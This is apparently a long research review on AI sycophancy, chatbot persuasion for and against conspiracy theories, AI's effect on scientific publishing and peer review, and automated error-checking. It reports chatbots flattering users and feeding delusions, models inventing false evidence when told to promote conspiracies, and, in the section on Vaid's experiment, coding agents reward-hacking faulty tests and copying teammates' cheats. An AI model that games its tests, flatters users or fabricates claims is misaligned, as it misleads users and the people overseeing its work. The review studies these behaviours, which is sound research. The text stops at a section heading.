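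Experiments suggest that warnings work less well on real people than on the simulated user. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested warning labels on 2,610 people who asked an AI for advice about personal conflicts. The labels changed what people thought of a sycophantic AI and made them less dependent on it, but its advice influenced them just as much. Torres came to suspect that his chatbot was flattering him, but he kept spiralling.

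Logs of real delusional spirals fit the idea that users and chatbots encourage each other. In *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), 15.3% of users' messages endorsed a delusion, compared with 28.6% of the chatbots' messages. A statistical model in which influence ran both ways fitted the conversations better than one in which the chatbot had no influence on the user. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that in 37.5% of messages, chatbots told users that the users or their ideas had grand significance. These conversations went badly, so they are weak evidence about ordinary ones, and they can't show how many of the users would have developed delusions anyway.

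Developers can reduce chatbots' flattery. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) cites a test called SpiralBench, which uses one AI to play a vulnerable user and another to grade the chatbot's replies. GPT-5 was much less sycophantic than GPT-4o and disagreed with the user more. But Batista and Griffiths used the later GPT-5.1, and it still tended to leave people more confident in a wrong guess. A chatbot can therefore become less flattering without becoming a better source of evidence.

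### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

A chatbot can also argue against what the user believes. The best-known evidence that this works is *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). Americans who believed a conspiracy theory described it and their evidence for it, and rated their belief from 0 to 100. Some then discussed the theory with GPT-4 Turbo, which had instructions to talk them out of it. The others discussed a neutral topic with the AI.

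The conversation had three rounds and took about eight minutes. In the first study, it lowered belief by 16.8 points more than the neutral conversation did. Afterward, 27.4% of the people who had it were below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4% of those who had the neutral conversation. In the second study, it lowered belief by 12.3 points more than the neutral conversation did. Belief in the first study had not significantly recovered two months later. The effect was smaller, about 6 points, among people who called the theory extremely important to them.

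In 2026, *Science* issued an expression of concern about the paper. In *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, Phelan wrote that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data in September 2026. The main analyses now included 2,044 people instead of 2,190, and the reduction was still about 20%. In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan said that he and his students had reproduced the result in two experiments of their own.

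Other experiments have found similar effects on more partisan beliefs. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, tested 1,802 Republicans who believed there was fraud in the 2020 election. A conversation that addressed each person's own claims reduced their confidence more than telling them they were wrong. The strongest believers changed the most, though they also had the most room to change. The experiments on motivated reasoning showed that people defend their own side, but many will still shift their views when someone answers their actual reasons.

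In all these experiments, the researchers told the AI which side to argue, and they chose the side that was almost certainly true.

### Talking people into them

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether AI could strengthen or weaken belief in conspiracy theories in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rating their belief between 25 and 75 out of 100. The researchers randomly assigned them to an AI that argued for or against it. They allowed the AI to invent evidence in every experiment except the third. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true.

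| Model | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

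In the first two rows, the AI moved people about as far towards a conspiracy as away from it, and GPT-4o's ordinary safeguards made no clear difference. The three newer models were more persuasive in both directions, with neither direction consistently ahead. In the first two experiments, people who heard the case for the conspiracy also found the AI's arguments stronger and more informative than those who heard the case against it did.

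Large changes of mind, which the averages obscure, were more common among people who heard the case against the theory. In the first experiment, 16% of them moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Arguing for a conspiracy mostly persuaded people that it might be true, while arguing against it led more of them to stop believing it.

Corrections worked well. After the first experiment, the researchers told people who had heard the case for the conspiracy that the AI might have lied, and a second AI went through the first one's false claims. Belief in the conspiracy fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the experiment. So in principle, false beliefs need not accumulate. But the correction came immediately, from someone who knew exactly which claims were false, whereas in ordinary life it may come months later or never. For ethical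 reasons, the researchers couldn't leave people misled to see whether the false beliefs would last.

In the fourth experiment, participants also wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it. After hearing the case against the theory, the proportion willing to share a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the proportion willing to share one opposing it rose by 22.2 points. The case for the theory had much less effect. Willingness to share a supporting post rose by 8.8 points with Claude and 8.5 with Grok, though both increases could be due to chance, and didn't significantly change with Gemini.

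People may be more careful in public because sharing something false could damage their reputation. If they behave the same way on real social media, false beliefs from an AI will spread less readily than corrections, even when the two are equally persuasive in private. But a person can act on a false belief without posting about it, for instance by refusing a vaccine.

All the participants were undecided, and the effects on firm believers or sceptics could differ. No group discussed a neutral topic, though earlier experiments had found almost no change in groups that did.

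### What happens when the AI has to be truthful

In the third experiment, GPT-4o was instructed to use only accurate and truthful arguments, whichever side it took. Its arguments against conspiracy theories stayed about as persuasive as before, but its arguments for them lost nearly two-thirds of their effect.

This happened in two ways. In 14.8% of conversations, the model didn't argue for the conspiracy as instructed, and often ended up arguing against it as it laid out the facts. In those conversations, participants' belief fell by an average of 14.4 points. When the model did argue for the conspiracy, its arguments had about 64% of their usual effect. Costello and colleagues attribute the drop largely to the model failing to follow its instructions, but these figures imply that the weaker arguments account for slightly more than half of it.

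Accurate claims can still persuade people of a false theory. In the first three experiments, belief also rose by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points in the most accurate quarter of pro-conspiracy conversations. Checking each claim separately won't catch this, because the AI could mention suggestive facts, leave out the context and let people draw the wrong conclusion, much like the truthful flatterer in the simulation.

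GPT-5.2 mostly did not follow instructions to promote conspiracy theories, even though it had not been told to be truthful. It argued against the theories in 62.5% of those conversations and refused outright in another 15.6%, so belief fell by 14 points among the people it was told to persuade. Only 3.6% of its claims were false. The other three models in that experiment followed the instructions at least 88% of the time.

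Most users never tell a chatbot to deceive them, so how it behaves without that instruction matters more to them. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that popular chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, and did better than search engines. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. These tests used questions about false stories and didn't include weeks of conversation with someone who already believed one.

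### Persuasion and accuracy

An organisation might also train an AI to be persuasive without intending it to lie. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested how such training affects accuracy in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 AI models, which tried to persuade them of a particular position. The researchers had an AI with web search check 466,769 factual claims from the conversations. On a sample of claims, its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers.

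The amount of information a model gave mattered most to how persuasive it was. A model told to use facts and evidence was 27% more persuasive than one told only to be as persuasive as possible, and each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 percentage points more agreement. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a percentage point on average.

Overall, 81% of the models' claims were accurate, but the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to focus on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. That version was also 3.5 points more persuasive than one from August 2024, but its claims were 12.5 percentage points less accurate.

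Hackenburg and colleagues estimated what would happen if someone combined all the most persuasive choices.

| Per conversation | Average condition | Most persuasive conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Change in agreement, in percentage points | 9.4 | 15.9 |
| Factual claims | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of claims that are inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |
| Inaccurate claims | 0.9 | 6.6 |
| Accurate claims | 4.7 | 15.5 |

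The last two rows follow from the ones above them. The number of accurate claims roughly triples, while inaccurate ones increase about sevenfold. Here, errors grow faster than useful output, at least if accurate claims made to persuade count as useful.

Inaccuracy itself doesn't seem to make models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, its claims became less accurate but no more persuasive. Across all conditions, inaccurate claims didn't predict persuasion once the analysis controlled for the total number of claims. A model producing as many relevant facts as it can may run out of reliable ones.

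The difference in topics probably explains why this result differs from the conspiracy experiments, where forcing the AI to be accurate made it less persuasive. Most political positions have many true facts to support them, so a model can drop the false claims and still make many arguments. A false conspiracy theory has fewer, so an AI that has to be accurate has less material. Truthfulness should therefore protect people most from plainly false claims, and least on questions where both sides can cite many true facts.

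Hackenburg and colleagues measured opinions, so they couldn't count how many people ended up wrong. Participants were also paid, and far fewer people may choose to spend nine minutes debating politics with a chatbot without being paid. Between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's persuasive effect remained after a month.

Among models that the researchers had trained in the same way for ordinary conversation, the larger, more capable ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Selecting replies for how much they changed people's minds reduced accuracy. When the researchers instead trained the same models to imitate successful conversations, the share of accurate claims rose by 4.9 percentage points, and the models' persuasiveness did not change significantly.

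## Whether AI-assisted research outruns the checking of results

Someone misled by a chatbot may have only her own judgement to rely on, but scientists share a system for checking claims. Editors select papers, reviewers criticise them, and other researchers sometimes repeat the work. Much of this depends on volunteers with limited time. If AI speeds up writing papers more than checking them, false findings could spread further and good ones could wait longer for confirmation.

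### How much output has grown

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied 2.1 million preprints, papers posted online before peer review. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts written before ChatGPT, and used the differences in wording to build a detector for abstracts that a language model had probably helped to write. They counted an author as a user of language models from the month of that author's first flagged abstract.

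Compared with similar authors who had no flagged abstracts, users posted 36.2% more papers on arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), 52.9% more on bioRxiv (biology) and 59.8% more on SSRN (social science and law). The increases were largest for people likely to be writing in a second language, ranging from 43% to 89% for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions.

Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, showed that dating an author's adoption of AI from their first flagged paper produces a rise in papers posted even if AI has no effect. The more papers an author posts in a month, the more likely the detector is to flag at least one. The months before the first flag contain no flagged papers by definition, so they tend to be months with few papers.

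Suppose an author posts one paper a month on average, with random variation, and the AI detector flags 15% of papers at random. The author will average 0.85 papers in the month before the first flag and 1 paper a month after it, an apparent rise of 18%. If the detector flags 30%, the apparent rise is 43%. When Renault and colleagues replaced the detector with a search for ordinary words such as "data" and "find", they got about the same rise.

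The original team replied with *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (2026). They compared the detector with random flagging at the same rate, and the detector still showed a rise in output 13% to 20% larger. In another test, the output of authors flagged in 2023 grew by 17% or 25% between early 2022 and early 2024, depending on how strict the detector was. Their most conservative comparison gave about 7%.

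These lower figures are safer to use than 36%, but they don't show that AI caused the increase. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge that people who were about to publish more anyway may have been quicker to adopt AI.

The data also end in June 2024, when AI mostly helped with writing. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes later systems that carry out whole projects. One produced complete papers for about $15 each, and another produced 100 papers in 228 hours.

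Total submissions have grown too. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) takes the figures below for the publishers and arXiv from their own reports. The figures for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, come from *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer* (Zong and Zhang, 2026).

| | Earlier | Later | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elsevier journals | 3.5 million (2024) | over 4.2 million (2025) | about 20% |
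| Springer Nature journals | – | 3.1 million (2025) | over 30% |
| arXiv | 248,823 (2024) | 284,486 (2025) | 14% |
| NeurIPS | 9,467 (2020) | 21,575 (2025) | 128% in five years |

For much of the twentieth century, the number of scientific publications grew by about 4% to 6% a year. Submissions can grow faster than research, because a paper that two journals reject and a third accepts counts as three submissions. NeurIPS has grown partly because AI has become a popular subject.

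*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) reports only a limited effect so far, based on about 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. But it examines language, such as word variety and the density of technical terms, and doesn't address how many papers there are or how many are wrong.

### Whether checking has kept pace

Editors find it harder to recruit reviewers than they used to. Achim cites data from a large submission system, where reviewers accepted 43% of invitations in 2018 and 22% in 2024. The number of invitations more than doubled over roughly the same period, so reviewers were agreeing to about as many reviews as before, or more. But editors had to ask about twice as many people to get each one.

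AI didn't start the decline in the share of peer-review invitations that lead to a completed review. At six ecology and evolution journals, that share fell from about 56% in 2003 to 37% in 2015.

Researchers also have to check their own work before submitting it. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for *AI in Science* (2026). On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put into more research. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Of those who saved time, 46% spent more than a quarter of that time checking AI output.

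These are self-reports from a study led by Google, which sells AI. The METR experiment with programmers showed how wrong people can be about the time they save. The backlog of untested hypotheses suggests that testing has become the slower step, but these hypotheses aren't errors as long as everyone remembers that they are untested.

Many of the checks that researchers describe are shallow. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), 52.8% said they ran AI-written code to see whether it worked, 19.4% read it, and 7.5% compared its output with a result they already had. Running the code catches crashes, but code that runs without crashing can still produce wrong results.

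*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) uses OpenAI's data on half a million messages from 1,819 scientists. The scientists asked ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its output after about a third of their requests, and did so more often when the task needed more expertise. The messages don't show how often they checked answers in other ways, such as by running an experiment.

Journal editors can also no longer use complex writing as a quick sign of a paper's quality. Kusumegi and colleagues scored the complexity of abstracts based on the length of their sentences and words. Among papers written without AI, those with more complex writing were more likely to have reached a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024, but among AI-assisted papers they were less likely to. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR, another AI conference, showed the same reversal.

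Kamitani and Shirakawa argue that polish is losing its value as evidence, and this is some of the real-world support their argument lacked. But published papers can be wrong, and if reviewers have come to dislike prose that reads like a chatbot's, they may reject some sound papers for their style.

### False findings in a public health survey

Determining whether errors are increasing, and not only the number of papers, requires examining the findings themselves. The US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) is a useful case because anyone can download its data. It records hundreds of variables on thousands of people through questionnaires, physical examinations and laboratory tests.

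Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025) describe a surge in formulaic NHANES papers in *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*. Each paper reports that a single factor, such as a substance in the blood, is associated with a disease. The review covered 341 studies, according to *Journal of Global Health’s Guidelines for Reporting Analyses of Big Data Repositories*.

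*Papermills as another challenge to research integrity and trust in science* explains how someone could produce such papers in bulk by comparing every variable with every other and keeping the pairs that are statistically significant. Suppose a group tests 200 factors against depression, and 10 of them are linked to it. With the usual 5% significance threshold and 80% power, the group should expect 8 true findings and 9.5 false ones, so more than half its findings would be false.

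The group can then publish each finding separately. A reader of one paper sees one test with a low *p*-value and doesn't know about the other 199. The same thing can happen without dishonesty if 200 teams test one factor each and only those with a positive result publish.

The standard remedy is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of accepted findings that are false. A common method ranks the *p*-values from lowest to highest and sets a different threshold for each rank. With 200 tests and a target of 5%, the threshold is 0.00025 for the lowest *p*-value, 0.0005 for the second lowest, and 0.0025 for the tenth lowest. The method accepts every result up to the last one in the ranking that meets its threshold. A result with a *p*-value of 0.03 would be accepted only if at least 120 of the 200 results were.

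Suchak and colleagues criticise the single-factor approach for avoiding the correction for multiple tests. An uncorrected finding may still be true, but its *p*-value greatly overstates the evidence for it. The correction also requires knowing how many tests were run, and readers can't tell that from separate papers by different teams.

Suchak and colleagues raise two other problems that the correction can't solve. One is that the diseases have many interacting causes. Suppose people with depression have less vitamin D because they spend less time outdoors. The association would be real and would pass any correction, but someone who concluded that vitamin D prevents depression could still be wrong. The other problem is selective use of the data, since researchers who can choose which survey years or age groups to include can try several versions of an analysis and report the best one.

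Some teams publish the same finding. *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era* identifies 411 papers that pair the same factor with the same disease as another paper.

| | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All papers using NHANES | 2,535 | 5,182 |
| Redundant papers | 12 | 198 |
| Redundant share | 0.5% | 3.8% |

Three pairings had six papers each. If all six teams used the same survey, a chance pattern in the data could have misled them all, even though a reader might take their papers for one discovery and five successful replications.

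The evidence that AI caused the surge is circumstantial. The timing fits, since ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022, and AI makes it easy to write a paper to a formula. Suchak and colleagues also point to paper mills, businesses that sell ready-made papers and could easily adopt the method. But ordinary statistics software could run these analyses long before ChatGPT, and it's impossible to tell from a count of papers which authors used AI.

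Journals have started to respond. *More science friction for less science fiction* (Byrne and Stender, 2025) reports that similar manuscripts have overwhelmed some journals, and advises editors and reviewers on recognising them. The *Journal of Global Health* wrote its guidelines for the same reason, and mentions a similar wave of weak genetic studies using the UK Biobank, another large database.

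### Why cheaper papers could mean less verified knowledge

If AI makes papers easier to write, reviewers may have too many to read. In a mathematical model by Peter Achim, an economist at the University of York, easier writing can also reduce the amount of knowledge that peer review confirms, even when the number of researchers stays fixed and editors make the best possible decisions.

In the model, researchers know how good their own work is. An editor doesn't, but can see each paper's "scope" (how ambitious and elaborate it is) and uses this to decide how deeply reviewers should examine it. Reviewers volunteer their time, and offer more when they expect an hour of reviewing to confirm more valuable science.

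Suppose an editor gives short papers a light review and ambitious papers a thorough one. Researchers prefer a thorough review because it can establish more of their claims. A thorough review is worth three weeks' work to a weak researcher and five to a strong one. An ambitious paper takes either of them four extra weeks to write, so only the strong researcher writes one, and the editor can give the thorough reviews to the better work.

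Now AI cuts the extra writing time to one week. The weak researcher will write an ambitious paper too, so the editor can no longer tell the two apart. The editor has three options.

1. Demand even more ambitious papers, until the extra work again takes more than three weeks. Reviewers then have to read all the extra material.
2. Make the two kinds of review more alike, so that the weak researcher has less to gain from imitation. Reviewers then spend more time on weak work and less on strong work.
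3. Treat everyone the same, which gives up on telling them apart.

Each option wastes reviewers' time or directs it to the wrong papers. Achim proves that as the effort needed to write a paper approaches zero, keeping any fixed difference in reward between the two kinds of paper eventually requires more reviewing time than any finite supply can provide.

He then shows that, once writing is easy enough, making it easier still can't help the editor and may hurt. At that stage, the only thing that can limit the editor is the risk that weak researchers will imitate strong ones. The best policy available after writing gets easier would also have worked just before, when imitation was harder, so the editor could have confirmed at least as much knowledge then with the same amount of reviewing time.

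Reviewers can make the loss worse by volunteering fewer hours when each hour confirms less. Suppose the burden of reviewing grows with the square of the hours, and 1% more reviewing time would confirm 0.5% more knowledge. A small initial loss then grows by about a third, so a 3% loss becomes about 4%.

### When the model doesn't apply

The result depends on the assumptions that editors can judge quality only by scope, that writing eventually takes almost no effort, and that AI doesn't make reviewing easier. It also depends on researchers not paying for reviews and on reviewers caring about the value of what they confirm.

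If editors could see the quality of the work, easier writing would never reduce verified knowledge in the model, and might increase it. The loss of verified knowledge stops in some versions, where the editor eventually treats all researchers alike and easier writing then has no further effect. In others, good research is easier to check when it's ambitious, so treating the groups of researchers differently remains worthwhile and the decline continues. Society may still gain overall because it uses fewer resources to produce research.

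The model doesn't estimate how easy writing must become before the decline begins. Kusumegi and colleagues' finding about complex prose fits the idea that editors are losing a useful signal, although complex prose isn't the same as ambitious research. The reviewing data fit less well, because the rate at which reviewers accept invitations began falling long before language models, and the total number they accept hasn't clearly fallen.

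In the model, AI could also reduce verified knowledge without adding errors to it. In Achim's detailed example of how reviewing might work, reviewers sometimes fail to confirm a good idea but never confirm a bad one. Errors would grow only if people relied on papers that nobody had properly checked, but people often do this.

### Better tools, better screening and fees

Achim shows that better checking tools would increase verified knowledge, or at least not reduce it. If software checks the calculations and code, reviewers can spend their time on questions that need an expert. They may also volunteer more time, because they can get more done in each hour.

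Better screening would give editors reliable early evidence of quality, of a kind that weak researchers can't fake, so they wouldn't have to infer quality from how much work went into a paper. This evidence becomes more valuable as writing takes less effort.

A fee for ambitious papers could replace the deterrent lost when they became quicker to write. In the example, a fee worth three weeks' work would bring the total burden of an ambitious paper back to four weeks, so only the strong researcher would submit one. The fee has to depend on the type of paper, because a flat fee adds the same burden to both types. It may discourage submissions, but it doesn't help the editor tell the types apart. Achim cites a census of 500 economics journals, of which 22.6% charged a submission fee, with a median of $143, but journal fees are typically flat.

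Fees also favour researchers with money, and the model measures everyone's costs on the same scale. A well-funded weak researcher might pay a fee that a strong researcher in a poor country couldn't afford. Paying reviewers by the hour would attract more of their time but wouldn't reward them for reading carefully.

arXiv has tried a stricter kind of screening. In October 2025, as Ma recounts, its computer science section began to require that survey articles, which summarise other people's research, pass peer review first. This protects arXiv's readers but sends more work to the journals.

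Ma doubts that better AI will be enough, because paper mills can keep using the cheapest system even if the best ones become reliable. Ma also argues that one person can produce many papers at almost no cost, while someone has to check each paper individually. This second argument is weaker because it holds only while good checks remain expensive, and an automated check that costs a few cents could also run on every paper.

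Ma proposes that authors publish a "blueprint" alongside each paper, which breaks the argument into claims, evidence and assumptions and shows how they connect. The blueprint would resemble the linked arguments that Engelbart imagined. A reviewer could check it one link at a time, which would apply Ashby's point about testing an answer in parts.

Zong and Zhang point out that researchers already do a lot of checking that goes to waste. One researcher checks a key step in a proof, another runs the code, and neither publishes the result, so the next reader has to start again. They propose a shared record of who checked what and how thoroughly.

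### When AI systems cite each other

In *Dead Science Walking* (2026), Kargi Chauhan argues that AI research systems could treat each other's claims as independent evidence. Suppose one system reads a false finding and repeats it in a review article. A second system finds both the original study and the review, counts two sources, and repeats the finding in its own paper. A third system then counts three sources. All the support comes from one study, even though none of the systems made anything up.

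In the earlier example of 1,000 hypotheses, a successful replication raised the chance that a finding was true from 64% to 97%. Someone who mistook an AI-written summary for a replication would also put the chance at 97%, when it was still 64%.

Chauhan expects the problem to be worse because journals prefer positive results. A group that tried to repeat 100 psychology studies succeeded with only about 36%. If 92% of published hypotheses appear to have succeeded, the literature overstates its success by 56 percentage points, which Chauhan calls the "null result gap". An AI system that learns from such a literature will encounter too few failures.

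Chauhan then estimates how much an AI system would amplify the bias. It might favour positive results by a factor of 1.4 when it searches for papers, 1.3 when it summarises them and 1.2 when it judges the outcome, which multiply to about 2.2. Chauhan chose these factors as cautious round numbers, guided by other studies, rather than measuring them in an AI research system, and assumed that every stage pushes in the same direction. Multiplying the psychology gap by 2.2 gives 1.22, which is too large to be a difference between two proportions, so Chauhan treats the result only as an index.

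Researchers have observed some of the component problems. In one study that Chauhan cites, GPT-4o mini wrote 6,510 quality reports on 217 papers that journals had retracted or that had other known problems, and none of the reports mentioned the retractions or problems. In another, ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Grok used 84 of 93 retracted articles about stem cells in their answers. These were older models, and a system that looks up each paper's status could avoid the mistake.

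GPTZero, a company that makes software for detecting AI-written text, also found 100 invented citations in 51 papers that NeurIPS had accepted in 2025, and more than 50 in papers submitted to ICLR for 2026. The NeurIPS cases show that several reviewers can approve a paper without noticing that one of its sources doesn't exist. Chauhan presents the invented citations as a small-scale example of AI claims reinforcing each other, but citing a nonexistent paper isn't a case of one system relying on another's work.

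Chauhan offers an argument, but no direct evidence, for the full loop in which AI systems cite each other until a false claim looks well established. Tracing each citation back to the original data would expose the double counting. Chauhan also proposes databases of failed experiments, tests of whether AI systems notice retractions, and a requirement to disclose what literature a system has read.

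### Cheating that spreads between AI agents

An experiment on programming agents shows how bad work can pass from one AI system to another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so a correct program would fail it. Vaid told them not to tailor their code to the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for instance by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

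Most of the 17 experiments used one model, gpt-5.6-luna. In many of the experiments, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code, usually with a label showing whether the system had accepted it. The figures below come from several experiments, so small differences between the figures mean little.

| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
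| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A cheat marked as accepted, with a note that an audit had reversed this | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, and nearly always rejected | 34% |

The AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but the rejected cheats stayed in the record, where other agents could copy them. A system that catches almost every error can therefore still help errors spread if it leaves them where others will reuse them.

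In teams whose record was still empty, 33% of agents cheated in the first round without an example to follow. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When agents working alone saw that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and did not see the sentence.

Of the agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated again on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that hadn't seen one. The difference almost disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

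Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each could see the work of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. Whether cheating spread depended on the problem. On one, it rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, while on another, none of the 3,055 other agents cheated.

Models differed just as much. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This may not be true of Claude models in general, since Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

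Warnings helped, especially when they came early. With one cheater in a team's record and no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated. That fell to 12 after one message from an honest agent that named the faulty test, and to 2 after two messages. But once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning. Vaid recommends that systems run hidden tests before marking any work as accepted.

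Cheating is an imperfect proxy for false belief, because an agent that writes code to satisfy a faulty test may know that the code is wrong. Many of the agents explained that they copied the cheat because the system had accepted it, which is a reason to think it was allowed but not that it was correct. A scientist who repeats a false finding usually believes it. She might drop it once someone showed her the mistake, but an agent that already knows about the mistake would learn nothing from a correction.

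However, an agent's cheating can mislead others, because a person who sees only that the program passed its tests will probably conclude that it works.

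## How well AI and proof checkers find mistakes

The AI reviewer in Vaid's experiment rejected nearly every cheat. If AI can check research as easily as it helps to write it, correction may keep up with new research. Kamitani and Shirakawa assumed that correction would stay slow, and Achim's model predicts a loss of verified knowledge only on the assumption that AI doesn't make reviewing easier. Both assumptions now look doubtful for mistakes that a careful reader could find in the paper itself.

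### Mistakes in 2,500 published papers

In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) built a checker from GPT-5 and ran it on 2,500 machine-learning papers from the conferences ICLR and NeurIPS and the journal TMLR. The checker looks only for objective mistakes, such as a wrong formula, a miscalculation or a table that contradicts the text.

1. One copy of GPT-5 reads the paper and lists possible mistakes.
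2. A second copy rechecks each item, drops apparent false alarms, and marks any mistake that could change a result or mislead readers.
3. A smaller model sorts the mistakes by type.
4. GPT-5 proposes a correction or reports that there is no immediate fix.

The checker flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper, and at least one in 99.2% of papers. About 54% were in formulas and other mathematics, 31% in the text, 9% in tables and figures, and 5% in cross-references. Most were minor, but the checker flagged at least one potentially serious mistake in 24% of the ICLR papers, 31% of the NeurIPS papers and 36% of the TMLR papers. In one paper, a proof relied on a ratio of probabilities that doesn't exist, which invalidated three of the four main theoretical results.

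The researchers examined 316 of these flags, from 60 papers, and confirmed 263 (83.2%) as real mistakes. Some false alarms came from unusual notation. Others came from the software that converts PDFs to text, which in one case dropped a square root sign and made a correct formula look wrong. The 83.2% is a little uncertain because the researchers had built the checker and had picked only papers with at least one flag marked as serious.

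The proposed corrections were less reliable. For 240 confirmed mistakes, the checker offered 207 fixes, of which 157 (76%) were right, so it correctly fixed only 65% of the mistakes. An author who accepted every fix without reading it would still have a mistake about a quarter of the time. Still, the process costs less than $0.50 per paper, so checking all 2,500 would cost less than $1,250.

The average number of flagged mistakes per paper rose from 3.8 at NeurIPS 2021 to 5.9 at NeurIPS 2025, and from 4.1 at ICLR 2018 to 5.2 at ICLR 2025. This doesn't show that AI made papers worse, because Bianchi and colleagues didn't record which authors used AI, and other things changed over those years. Submissions to ICLR grew from about 1,000 for 2018 to more than 19,000 for 2026, which may have left reviewers less time for each paper. NeurIPS also began to require appendices in the main file in 2024,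 so the checker had more pages to search. The extra pages can't fully explain the rise at NeurIPS, because the number still rose when only the first ten pages of each paper were checked.

The checker may also be less accurate on newer papers. If GPT-5 misinterprets recent methods more often because its training data covered them less, it will raise more false alarms, which will look like a rise in mistakes. The researchers measured precision for all years combined, so their results can't rule this out.

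### Precision, recall and the time that false alarms take

The 83.2% is the checker's precision, the share of its flags that are real mistakes. Its recall is the share of real mistakes that it flags. A checker that reports only the most obvious mistakes can have high precision but low recall, while one that flags every sentence has perfect recall but is useless.

Suppose 100 papers contain 200 mistakes in total. A checker flags possible mistakes, and a person needs 20 minutes to check each flag. The checker has a cautious setting and a lenient one.

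| | Cautious | Lenient |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 150 | 800 |
| Real mistakes among them | 120 | 160 |
| Precision | 80% | 20% |
| Recall | 60% | 80% |
| Hours needed to check every flag | 50 | 267 |
| Hours spent on false alarms | 10 | 213 |

The cautious setting finds 120 mistakes and takes 25 minutes of checking for each. The lenient setting finds 40 more, but these take another 217 hours, or more than five hours each. With only 50 hours, people can check 150 flags on either setting. They will confirm 120 mistakes on the cautious setting, but only about 30 on the lenient one if they choose flags at random. A checker with higher recall can therefore leave more mistakes uncorrected when people have limited time to check its flags.

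False alarms are a bigger problem when critical errors are rare. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that lists ten possible problems each time it reads a paper and has a 10% chance of finding a critical error. Ten runs produce about 100 flags, and on average one of them identifies the critical error. If the runs are independent, there is a 35% chance that none finds it.

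To estimate recall, Bianchi and colleagues planted 90 mistakes in copies of five of their own papers. The checker found 60% of them, ranging from 54% of wrong cross-references to 67% of mistakes in formulas. Taken at face value, the two rates imply that the checker flags about 3.9 real mistakes in the average paper (4.66 × 0.832), out of about 6.5 in total (3.9 / 0.60).

A checker can save time by marking which flags are serious. People judged 86 of the 263 confirmed mistakes to be serious, and the checker marked 76 as serious, including 62 of those 86. Someone who read only the 76 would see 72% of the serious mistakes and skip most of the minor ones. She would also have to read any false alarms the checker marked as serious, which these figures leave out.

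### Errors that break a paper's claims

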